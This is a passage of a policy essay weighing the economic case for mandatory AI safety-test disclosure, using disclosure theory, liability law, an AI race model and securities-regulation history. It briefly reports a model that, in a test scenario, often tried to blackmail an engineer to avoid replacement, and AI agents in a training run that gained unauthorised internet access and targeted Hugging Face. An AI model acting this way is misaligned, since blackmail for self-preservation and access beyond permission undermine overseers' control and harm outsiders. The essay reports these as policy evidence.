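Companies publish what helps sell the model. Almost all of them reported their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk test results when they released it. This is roughly what theory predicts when disclosure has costs and buyers can't be sure which tests a company has run. But when a company publishes no risk results, the index's researchers, like the buyers in Dye's model, can't tell whether it is hiding them or never ran the tests. The index also counts risks such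 as bias, which the state laws don't cover.

Some findings support the critics. The three highest-scoring companies, led by IBM with 95, sell mainly to businesses. That fits the idea that demanding customers get more information, although IBM's flagship was a small model and high scorers may simply take the survey more seriously. Erlei and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe a less encouraging pattern in food labelling, where makers of healthy products disclosed voluntarily but makers of unhealthy ones often did not.

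In 2025, developers released several well-known models with late or missing safety documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short document describing a model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because, it said, this was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. But Google and xAI did publish within weeks, and OpenAI's explanation was at least arguable, since it already had more capable models on the market.

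Despite these gaps, developers have voluntarily disclosed a large amount, some of it unflattering. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, is about 120 pages long. It reports that, in an artificial scenario, the larger model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that summer and published what they found. No American law required any of this, and critics of a mandate can reasonably point out that the market leaders were already doing much of what SB 53 now requires.

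The record from 2026 is weaker evidence of voluntary behaviour because California's law has applied since January, and large developers may now be publishing system cards because the law requires it. Companies' promises are still voluntary, and some have become weaker. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a July review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI. The reviewers gave no company more than a C+ and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. Those commitments covered safety measures in general, so the review doesn't show that the companies published fewer test results, but it does suggest that customers can't count on a voluntary practice to continue.

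### The standard this evidence meets

The evidence easily meets the lowest of the three standards. Verrecchia, Dye and their successors describe plausible mechanisms by which developers would withhold results, and participants in laboratory experiments behaved much as those mechanisms require.

The middle standard requires evidence that the failure occurs. Officials can show that, before the state laws, voluntary publication was incomplete, varied between companies, and favoured good news over bad. This goes beyond the bare claim that information is asymmetric, which Circular A-4 treats as insufficient, and probably satisfies Chilson and Rinehart's request for the "likely existence" of a failure. But officials lack a documented case of a customer who bought a model, or paid too much for it, because the developer had withheld a safety result. A critic who insists on such a case can fairly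 say that the evidence does not fully meet the middle standard.

The highest standard is out of reach, because none of this research estimates what the missing results cost buyers.

The leading developers already published long reports, so officials would struggle to show that the market failed to produce them. The case for intervention is stronger where there is better evidence of a market failure. Some companies published late or not at all, and even the leaders often left out details such as the information an outsider would need to repeat a test.

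## Harm to people outside the sale, and competition between developers

Developers could have too little reason to test even if they all published their results and every buyer understood them, because much of the harm that testing might prevent would fall on people who didn't buy the product.

### A test that buyers won't pay for

Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $10 million and prevent expected losses of $4 million to its customers and $50 million to people outside the sale. Suppose also that everyone knows these figures. Customers will pay up to $4 million more for the tested model, so the developer would lose at least $6 million by testing and skips the test. This saves $10 million but leaves $54 million in expected losses that testing would have prevented.

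Publishing the figures would not change the customers' decision, because the customers already know them. The outsiders would gain by paying for the test themselves, and a single water utility facing the whole $50 million might do so. But the losses will usually fall on thousands of people who can't tell in advance that they will be victims, and each would rather let the others pay.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a single developer whose system might harm both its users and other people. Households pay less for a system that might harm its users, but the possible harm to everyone else doesn't affect the price. The developer bears that wider harm only as one member of the public. If it expects to lose more than it gains from an immediate full release, it first tries the system on a small group to learn whether a full release is worthwhile.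 If it is optimistic enough, it releases to everyone at once. The model therefore predicts some testing, but too little.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists this problem among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is sexual imagery made without a person's consent, where the harm falls on the victim rather than the maker of the AI system. They say it is well documented that this harm occurs, but data on how common or severe it is are limited. Officials could therefore meet the middle standard for showing a market failure in this case, but not the highest. However, this kind of harm falls outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.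 More generally, Bengio and colleagues say only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between companies' incentives and society's interests.

### Sharing tests with rivals and losing sales to them

Developers also hesitate to pay for testing because rivals can use what it produces. Suppose a method for detecting when a model deliberately underperforms costs $10 million to develop and is worth $3 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $15 million, but none will spend $10 million to get $3 million. Individual test results can also help rivals. As Bengio and colleagues note, separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities, so one company's account of a flaw can help another find the same flaw.

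A disclosure mandate spreads this knowledge but doesn't pay anyone to create it. A developer that must share a new method with its competitors has less reason to invent one. The state laws limit this effect by requiring only summaries and allowing companies to redact trade secrets, although rivals then learn less. Public funding for research on test methods would address the weak incentive more directly.

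Testing also takes time. Suppose two developers would each earn $90 million if both spent an extra month testing, and $80 million if neither did, because an accident would drive customers away from both. If only one tests, it earns $60 million, while its rival reaches the market first and earns $110 million. Each developer earns more by skipping the month, whatever the other does. So both skip it, and each earns $10 million less than if both had tested.

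Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure, warning that a company that delays a release risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well they work over the long term. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together. According to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he also asked the federal government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". A company under this pressure would make such a request, but so might an incumbent that wanted to compete less.

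If developers had to publish how long and how thoroughly they tested, each could see whether the others were keeping to an agreement on testing. This would matter most between companies that release models repeatedly, since a company that tested less than agreed could expect its rivals to do the same next time. But publication could also lower standards. A developer that learns its rival tests for only two weeks might cut its own testing from a month to two weeks.

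### Models that reached outside organisations

In 2026, models under development reached organisations that had no part in the work. At a panel in Washington in October, Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that AI agents had gained internet access without authorisation during an OpenAI training run between May and July. He said the agents, which are systems that can take actions through other software, had targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Keith, 2026, *Panel*, reports his account). Anthropic's twenty visa applications to the State Department are a milder case.

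These incidents show that harm to outsiders occurs, but they provide little evidence of its size. Nobody at the panel is reported to have estimated Hugging Face's losses.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that developers fail to disclose. OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible for the attack, and Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government. A critic of mandates can fairly count both as voluntary disclosures. A defender can reply that the record leaves out any incident that no outsider noticed and no developer reported, so the known cases can't show how often companies stay silent.

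A published summary of test results probably wouldn't have protected Hugging Face either, since these agents were still in training and California's summary isn't due until release. Hugging Face would have needed to know whether OpenAI had isolated its training environment properly and was watching the agents closely enough, as the panel asked. The state laws' incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risks come closer to providing that information. Both episodes happened during training or testing, so requiring more testing without better isolation could increase the danger to outsiders.

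### Whether liability already makes developers pay

The Trump administration mainly responds to harm of this kind by saying that developers are already liable for it. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). In an earlier television interview summarised by Asianet Newsable, he argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harms from AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that making developers liable is the "best way to guarantee safety". According to etnet's *特朗普擬以法律責任約束AI行業，失控模型責任問題成焦點* (2026), Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, consider existing liability law more effective than new regulation. Clayton's task force is still considering mandatory incident reports, so he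 doesn't treat liability as a complete substitute for disclosure.

Economic theory strongly supports this position. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) shows that a company that always pays for the harm it causes will choose the level of care that minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents. If the developer in the first example had to compensate outsiders in full, the $10 million test would save it $50 million in damages and bring in $4 million from customers. It would run the test without an official having to estimate the risk beforehand. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using liability in this way for AI. Vox's *Can the courts save us from dangerous AI?* explains that he would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care, as companies that use explosives must, when a system creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk despite that care.

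In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the choice between lawsuits and safety regulation depends on four things: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run. For frontier developers, the biggest problems with relying on lawsuits are that the company might be unable to pay and might escape being sued.

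#### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of harm as if it caused $30,000. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could spend $30 million on tests that would lower the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The tests would save society an expected $200 million. But a developer that is liable whether or not it was careful expects to save only $20 million in damages, less than the tests cost, so it doesn't run them.

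A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, gives a stronger incentive. Testing would cut the developer's expected payment from $40 million to nothing, so it would be worth spending the $30 million on testing. Shavell proves this advantage more generally, but also finds that negligence fails when a company's assets are small enough. The rule also works only if the court can tell what testing would have been adequate.

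The largest developers could probably pay for a disaster near the bottom of New York's range, which starts at $1 billion in property damage. A company close to the $500 million revenue threshold might not be able to, and no developer could pay for the worst disasters that the laws' supporters fear.

Such companies also have little reason to insure themselves fully. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the buyer would never have had to bear. The Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the act caps liability at the most insurance the nuclear industry can get. The cap helps ensure that victims are paid quickly, but does not address damage above it.

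#### Harm that nobody traces or sues over

A developer will also give less weight to harm it may never be sued for. In the first example, the test pays for itself if it saves the developer $6 million in damages to outsiders, on top of the $4 million from customers, so the developer will test if it expects to pay for more than 12% of the harm to outsiders. This is a point in favour of liability, which can change what a company does without working perfectly. But if only one victim in ten can trace the harm and win compensation, the developer expects the test to save it $9 million, which is less than the test costs, and skips it.

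Victims may find it hard to do even that well. Keith reports that to win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. Someone whose bank account is emptied may not know that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. If the victim finds out, the developer can blame the user who gave the instructions or a company that modified the model.

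American courts have settled few of these questions. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, describes *St. Clair v. X.AI*, in which a woman alleges that a chatbot, at users' request, altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She sued only the company that made the chatbot, so the case may help show how far a developer is responsible for what its users do. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product-liability standards to AI developers.

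Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, describes an "implicit liability wall" around software in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Software companies disclaim liability in their contracts, and lawyers have struggled to establish what counts as careful development. The disclaimers shouldn't bind outsiders, who never signed them, but the uncertainty about careful development affects everyone who sues. Ball opposes making developers pay for everything their customers do with a model, but in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)* he says a developer should be liable if a model escapes during an internal test and scams people. If courts agree with him, liability will work reasonably well in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which had one identifiable victim and a developer that admitted its agents were responsible.

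#### Developers who underestimate the risk

Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability can fail even when a developer is certain to pay for the damage it causes, if the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose the public puts the chance of a $10 billion accident at 1 in 100 and the developer puts it at 1 in 10,000. The developer expects to pay $1 million instead of $100 million, so it has less reason to test. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator should decide whether a system needs testing and, after seeing the results, whether the developer may release it, which goes well beyond disclosure. Their conclusion also assumes that society's estimate of the risk is right, but a developer that knows its own model well may have better grounds for its optimism.

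Liability is still useful despite these weaknesses. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that regulation also falls short, because the authority knows too little about the risk, and that it is generally best to use both. A disclosure mandate suits this combination better than a design standard does, because officials can ask what a company found without knowing which precautions are right.

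### How disclosure could reduce the harm

Disclosure doesn't make a developer pay for harm to outsiders. In the example of the $10 million test, disclosure can help only if someone who learns the results gives the developer a reason to act or protects the people at risk.

One way disclosure could protect outsiders is through the courts. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* explains that a court can't include a precaution in its standard of care if it can't observe it, so the negligence rule gives companies no reason to take that precaution. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about testing makes it hard to establish liability after an accident. They cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner was at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't have one. A court could likewise learn from published tests that a precaution was available and affordable,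 even if few developers took it.

Insurers can encourage developers to be careful before an accident happens. In Shavell's analysis, a fully insured company takes the right amount of care if its insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't observe it, insurance weakens the company's incentive to be careful. An insurer can ask for test results privately, so a public mandate would help it mainly by making results comparable between developers. That benefit would not extend to developers without insurance.

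Investors will care about harm to outsiders to the extent that it could cost the company money, so the pressure they put on developers mostly originates with courts and regulators. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on how well they manage risk, not only on whether they meet the minimum rules. The nuclear industry has had specific liability laws since the 1950s, but AI developers do not yet face anything comparable.

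Some customers will pay to protect strangers because they care or fear being blamed. The AI LEAD Act would give them another reason, since it would also make companies that misuse AI tools liable for the harm. In the example, customers would have to value the test at $10 million instead of $4 million for their money alone to be enough.

Legislators and regulators have the most power, because they can require the test or the safeguard itself. They are also the slowest to act, and they may do nothing. The studies of emissions reporting that the Ninth Circuit relied on are encouraging, since greenhouse gases also mostly harm outsiders. But companies' carbon dioxide emissions are much easier to compare than the reliability of their biology filters.

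Information can also go straight to the people at risk. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. According to FedScoop, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency oversee Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. A water utility would be safer if it learned through such a channel which of its weaknesses a new model could exploit, even if the developer changed nothing. The utility would need the details quickly and in private, which a public summary can't provide.

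### When knowing about rivals raises the danger

Telling competitors more about one another can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes a number, e, for how much the teams mind losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

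The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, fierce rivalry (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters less, milder rivalry (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing about capability choose full safety, because cutting it would improve their chances too little to justify the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and its safety level in this case is half its capability. When both capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.25, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The second row shows that making capabilities public can be safer than letting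 each team know only its own, but in this model it is always safest for teams to know neither.

The teams in the model learn about capability, but not about how carefully their rivals test. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could agree to take fewer risks, and warn that secrecy can undermine the trust such agreements need. Disclosing safety work could therefore make the race less dangerous, even though disclosing capability makes it more dangerous. The model is also very simple, with one winner, no regulator, and no customers who might leave a careless developer.

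A filter's failure rate is mainly about safety, but rivals can also learn how capable a model is from its score on expert virology questions. This probably matters little for released models, since nearly all the leading developers already publish capability results and competitors can usually try the models themselves. It matters more for models that a company uses only internally. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than those available to the public, and a rival could learn from a published score for one of these that it had fallen behind. This is a good reason for New York to collect its quarterly summaries of internal risks in confidence.

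## Securities disclosure and what was known before and after the rules

Theoretical models can show that disclosure might help or backfire, but not which effect is larger in practice. Securities law has the longest record of evidence on that question. Since 1933, the United States has required companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to describe their business and finances. Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether this helped investors.

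### What Congress knew

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company offering new securities to register them and give buyers a prospectus. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required exchange-listed companies to file regular reports.

Congress passed these laws soon after investors had lost a great deal of money. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 90% between September 1929 and July 1932. A House committee reported that Americans had bought about $50 billion of new securities in the decade after the First World War and that half of them had proved worthless. These figures don't measure a market failure, because a depression can ruin investors even when every company has told them the truth. The committee didn't try to estimate how much of the $25 billion loss buyers would have avoided if they had been better informed, which it would have needed to do to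 measure one.

The Senate's hearings produced better evidence. In February 1933 Ferdinand Pecora, the banking committee's lawyer, questioned executives of National City Bank, whose securities affiliate had sold bonds issued by Peru and by the Brazilian state of Minas Geraes. The firm's files contained warnings about Peru's bad debt record and scathing criticism of how Minas Geraes officials handled money. Buyers heard about neither, and the Minas Geraes prospectus praised the state's prudent management.

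In this case, a seller knew about a risk and hid it from customers, who then lost money. Officials have no such case for frontier models. Congress had evidence that the failure occurred, at least for some bonds, so it met the middle standard. It did not know how common such concealment was, and Pecora chose his examples to make a case. He had the documents only because the Senate could subpoena them. Legislators could use the same power to obtain AI developers' test records before deciding whether to impose a permanent duty on the industry.

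### Doubts about the original diagnosis

George Benston, an accounting scholar, argued that the market had already supplied much of this information. The New York Stock Exchange had its own disclosure rules, and by his count more than nine in ten of its companies had outside audits by 1934. About 62% published their sales figures. He also found little evidence of fraud in financial statements before the Acts. Pecora's bond cases don't contradict this, because they concerned prospectuses for new issues, while Benston mainly studied the regular accounts of listed companies.

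Paul Mahoney, a law professor, goes further in his history *Wasting a Crisis* (2015). He argues that politicians blamed the crash on dishonest markets without good evidence. He also argues that the 1933 Act mostly helped established investment banks, because its limits on sales before registration took effect made it harder for newer firms with large retail sales forces to compete. He and two co-authors had earlier studied the "stock pools", groups of traders whom the Senate accused of manipulating prices, and found little sign that they had harmed other investors.

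If Mahoney is right, Congress acted on vivid cases and misjudged the general problem. But his account of who gained from the 1933 Act is about its restrictions on selling securities, which a pure disclosure rule would not contain.

### Comparing new issues before and after 1933

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, published the first well-known statistical test in 1964. He compared new industrial stocks sold in 1923–28 with those sold in 1949–55, tracking their prices for five years relative to the whole market so that a general boom or slump wouldn't distort the result. In both periods, new common stocks fell by about a fifth relative to the market within a year. The later issues did significantly better after three and four years, but not after five. Stigler concluded that registration had no important effect on the quality of new issues. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that he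 had made errors and that the corrected data favoured the Act.

The spread of returns may be a better measure of a disclosure rule than the average. Suppose four companies each sell shares at $10, and five years later, after adjusting for the market, the shares are worth $2, $6, $14 and $18. Another four companies sell shares at $10 that end up worth $8, $9, $11 and $12. The average is $10 in both groups, but buyers in the first group made much larger mistakes about what they were buying. A disclosure rule that works should therefore narrow the spread, even if it leaves the average unchanged.

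In 1989, Carol Simon compared the abnormal returns on new issues before and after the Securities Act of 1933, meaning the part of returns that market-wide movements don't explain. The spread of these returns was significantly narrower after the Act. Average returns on New York Stock Exchange issues hardly changed, but young companies' issues on other markets had been badly overpriced before the Act and were not afterward. This suggests that the law helped most where buyers couldn't already rely on an exchange's rules and reputation.

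The spread could also have narrowed without buyers learning anything, if the companies whose shares ended at $2 and $18 had stopped selling to the public. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015), a survey of the research, points out that companies increasingly sold debt privately after the Acts, and that the shift was stronger among riskier bonds. The same objection applies to Gregg Jarrell's 1981 finding that registered bonds defaulted less often after the Acts.

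### Looking for a comparison group

Comparing the 1920s with later decades also mixes the effect of the law with the effects of the Depression and recovery. Researchers therefore need to compare against companies that operated in the same years but were not subject to the law.

In 1973, Benston compared New York Stock Exchange companies that had published their sales before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 with companies that began doing so because the Act required it. If the new information was valuable, the second group's stocks should have changed more. He found little evidence that they had become less risky relative to the first group's. But as Leuz and Wysocki note, the Act also affected the first group, because it turned a voluntary practice into an obligation. The companies in that group had also chosen to disclose, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

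In a 2012 study, Robert Daines and Charles Jones found that stocks on the exchanges, especially the smaller Curb Exchange, became easier to trade after the Acts relative to stocks outside the exchanges, which the Acts didn't cover. Economists expect this when buyers worry less that the seller knows something they don't. But the improvement was often larger for companies that had already disclosed a required item than for those disclosing it for the first time. Perhaps investors trusted the old disclosures more once the SEC enforced them, or perhaps something other than the Acts made trading easier.

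Other tests were less favourable. C. W. Chow found in 1983 that affected companies' shares had done worse than expected around events leading to the Acts. Mahoney and Jianping Mei studied price movements when companies filed their first mandatory reports. For companies already subject to the New York exchange's rules, they found no sign that investors learned anything new from the reports. Leuz and Wysocki judge the research on the original Acts inconclusive and, if anything, negative about their benefits.

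### The 1964 amendments

For thirty years, companies whose shares traded "over the counter" (OTC), through dealers instead of an exchange, largely escaped the reporting rules. Congress ordered an investigation in 1961, and the SEC's *Special Study of Securities Markets* (1963) surveyed what these companies told their shareholders and found serious gaps. This gave Congress much more systematic evidence of missing information than in 1934. The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964 extended the rules to OTC companies with more than $1 million in assets and, after a transition, at least 500 shareholders.

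This change gives researchers a better comparison group, because companies on the exchanges had been reporting since 1934. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) matched the most affected OTC companies with listed companies of similar size and ratio of accounting value to market value. From when the law was proposed until it took effect, the OTC companies' shares returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than expected. The shares gained about another 3.5% in the weeks around the announcements that the companies had begun to comply. The companies' operating performance also improved relative to companies the law didn't affect.

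One explanation for the gain in share prices is that disclosure makes managers work harder for shareholders. Disclosure may also reduce what insiders can take for themselves, in which case part of the gain was a transfer from insiders to shareholders, and society gained less than the rise in share prices.

Allen Ferrell (2007) also found positive returns, along with a fall in the volatility of OTC shares compared with listed ones. But Robert Battalio and colleagues (2011) doubted that the mandate had raised share values at all. When an OTC company announced that it would move to the New York Stock Exchange, its shares usually rose. If part of that rise came from investors expecting better disclosure, the rise should have shrunk after 1964, when OTC companies had to disclose anyway, but it didn't change significantly. Battalio and colleagues suggest this is because the dealers' association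 already required most OTC companies to send out certified accounts each year. Leuz and Wysocki reply that the SEC's rules could still have mattered if they were stricter or better enforced than the association's.

Even with a good comparison group and decades of price data, then, economists disagree about whether the information was missing in the first place.

### The companies that left

A 1999 rule required companies to file reports with the SEC to stay on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation system for small stocks. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that over 2,600 companies, 76% of that part of the market, ended up in the Pink Sheets instead. That market had lighter rules and fewer trades, so the move substantially reduced their share value. For most of these companies, reporting apparently would have cost more than it was worth.

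Shares in the companies that stayed and began to file became easier to trade, but their prices fell around the rule's announcement. Investors seem to have expected the extra disclosure to cost these companies more than it gained them. Shares in companies that had been filing all along rose and became permanently easier to trade, although these companies' own duties hadn't changed. Bushee and Leuz interpret this as an externality, perhaps because the whole market's reputation improved. That interpretation depends on whether, without the rule, these shares would have moved like those of the small Nasdaq companies they used for comparison.

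The departures are hard to classify as a success or a failure. *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?* (2006), a law review article that puts the number removed at over 3,000, criticizes the rule for sweeping potential fraud "under the rug". Investors could still buy the shares, but in a market where they had less information.

A frontier developer could avoid public disclosure in other ways. It could keep its most capable model for internal use, for which California requires a confidential summary of the risks but not a public one. It could also release the model through a company below the revenue threshold, if the law's definition of a developer allowed that. Someone evaluating SB 53 by reading published summaries would miss both cases.

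### Coffee against Easterbrook and Fischel

In 1984 the *Virginia Law Review* published two articles that set out the theoretical dispute. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that investors offer less for shares they can't evaluate, so a company raising money has a reason to hire an auditor, join an exchange with strict rules and promise to keep reporting. This argument is close to unravelling, but adds that companies can commit to future disclosure.

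Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that the argument fails when disclosure affects other companies. An airline's figures on fuel costs help investors value rival airlines, but the airline can't charge those investors, and its rivals may use the figures to compete with it. Each company may therefore publish less than investors as a group would want. Easterbrook and Fischel still doubted that regulators would choose the right amount, and saw little evidence in the existing studies that the SEC had. But they also recognised that without a federal rule, companies might face fifty state rules rather than a free market.

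John Coffee argued that the failure was larger. He treated information about companies as a public good. In his view, analysts do too little research because they can't keep their findings to themselves, and they waste effort by repeating one another's work. If ten analysts each spend $20,000 to estimate a figure that the company could publish for $5,000, publication would save $195,000 and free the analysts to study something else. Coffee also thought that Easterbrook and Fischel trusted managers too much, because an executive who plans to buy the company cheaply, or to trade on what he knows, gains from keeping other shareholders uninformed.

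Coffee's point about wasted effort applies well to frontier models, where an outsider would have to rebuild an expensive test and often couldn't run it even then. His point about managers applies less directly, because the conflict over safety results is mainly between the company and everyone else. Easterbrook and Fischel's main argument requires that other people's doubts hurt the developer financially, which happens only when those people are its customers or investors.

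Later research has not settled the dispute. Leuz and Wysocki conclude that evidence on the causal effects of disclosure rules is still rare, and that evidence on spillovers to other companies is even rarer, although spillovers are central to the economic case for regulation. They write that economists are "still far from being able to perform quantitative cost-benefit analyses". If the size of the market failure was still unmeasured eighty years after the Acts, a legislature required to measure it first would never have passed them. A critic can answer that, for the same reason, nobody can cite the Acts as a proven success.

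### How far the comparison with AI holds

Professional analysts read company reports, and their trades move the price that everyone pays, so a small shareholder who never reads a report is still partly protected. Far fewer people are paid to read safety summaries. A clinic that doesn't read them benefits from someone else's reading only if the developer responds by improving the filter or lowering the price.

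Some large customers of AI developers can get more detail about safety testing in private. The SEC banned the equivalent practice in securities markets in 2000 with Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stops listed companies from giving important information to favoured analysts or big shareholders before the public. According to Leuz and Wysocki, the rule reduced the advantage of well-connected investors. But it also seems to have reduced the total information available about some companies, particularly small ones and technology companies, partly because fewer analysts followed them. A similar ban for AI might lead developers to tell large customers such as banks less, instead of telling small ones such as clinics more.

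A share price can fall within minutes of bad news, which hurts the company and gives economists a drop to measure. The subscription price of an AI model doesn't drop when a system card reports a weak safeguard. Privately owned developers have no public share price, and a large listed company's share price depends on many other products. Researchers will therefore have trouble studying SB 53 the way Greenstone and colleagues studied the 1964 amendments.

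Financial reports also follow shared accounting standards, whereas two developers can report the failure rates of their biology filters after very different amounts of testing. Those standards came after the mandate, although accountants began with the advantage that every company already counted in dollars. Graham notes in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that the laws of 1933 and 1934 did not initially provide for standardised reporting, and that Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called them "a modest first installment". Investors, accountants and auditors came to depend on the reports and supported expanding them, and Congress strengthened the rules after later crises. The lack of standards is therefore a weak objection to starting a disclosure system for AI, but it is a good reason to expect little from the system's first years.

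The largest difference between securities and AI is that AI can hurt people who never bought it. Someone who buys a bad bond loses their own money, so they have a reason to read the prospectus and can refuse to buy. A water utility can't protect itself that way from an attacker who uses someone else's model. This weakens Easterbrook and Fischel's case for leaving disclosure to the market, because a developer loses little when people who aren't its customers are worried. It equally weakens any claim that publication will work for AI because it worked for shares.

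### Reaching AI developers through the SEC

The AI Disclosures Project, led by the economist Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, argues that the SEC should make companies report AI risks that are "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that companies report serious AI incidents as they happen and describe in each annual report how they test, monitor and oversee their systems.

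Their template is the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity, which requires a listed company to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Jia describes in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* how the SEC issued non-binding guidance in 2011 and 2018 before making disclosure compulsory. When it proposed the rule, the SEC noted that the press had reported some attacks that the victims left out of their filings. It could show that companies had withheld information by comparing their filings with these reports. Regulators usually have no such outside record of unpublished AI tests.

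Strauss and colleagues studied what companies already disclose about AI by collecting 7,856 filings that announced important events between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classified the filings with enough text, rating about two-thirds of them positive. Most concerned business deals, and safety rarely came up. This fits the pattern in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but it is weak evidence of concealment, since most companies sign many more deals than they have AI failures. Strauss and colleagues also say that lawsuits over misleading AI claims are rising almost exponentially, though their own counts are 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025.

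Strauss and colleagues argue that share prices can't show that companies are disclosing too little, because prices reflect only what the market already knows. A critic therefore can't treat calm investors as proof that companies are disclosing enough.

The proposal would have missed two of the best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were private when the brief appeared in October 2025 and private companies don't file regular public reports. Until 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to start reporting. The JOBS Act raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. An investment vehicle with many backers can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to count the backers individually and to cap private fundraising, for example at $1 billion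 over a company's lifetime. A developer would also come under the rules if it listed on a stock market, as Jia expects Anthropic or OpenAI to do.

Even then, investors need to know about a risk only as far as it could cost them money. If a developer with $20 billion in assets caused a $200 billion disaster, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss. Anthropic's twenty visa applications would almost certainly not have been material. A decision to weaken a biology filter might be material, since Strauss and colleagues include major changes to safety guardrails among the events to report.

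Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, deliberately base disclosure on materiality rather than on thresholds for what a model can do, and they say that stories of a runaway superintelligence don't belong in company filings. Their scheme would cover failed loan models and service outages, which SB 53 does not, but it would reach catastrophic risk only indirectly. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended narrower guidance, under which companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and products. None of this would require a developer to publish test results.

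### The climate rule

The SEC's climate rule shows the risk of relying on the agency when people disagree over whether the market has failed. In March 2024 the commissioners voted three to two to make listed companies disclose material climate risks, how they manage them, and the financial effects of severe weather. Large companies would also have had to report material greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The SEC estimated the annual cost per company at less than $197,000 to more than $739,000, averaged over the first ten years.

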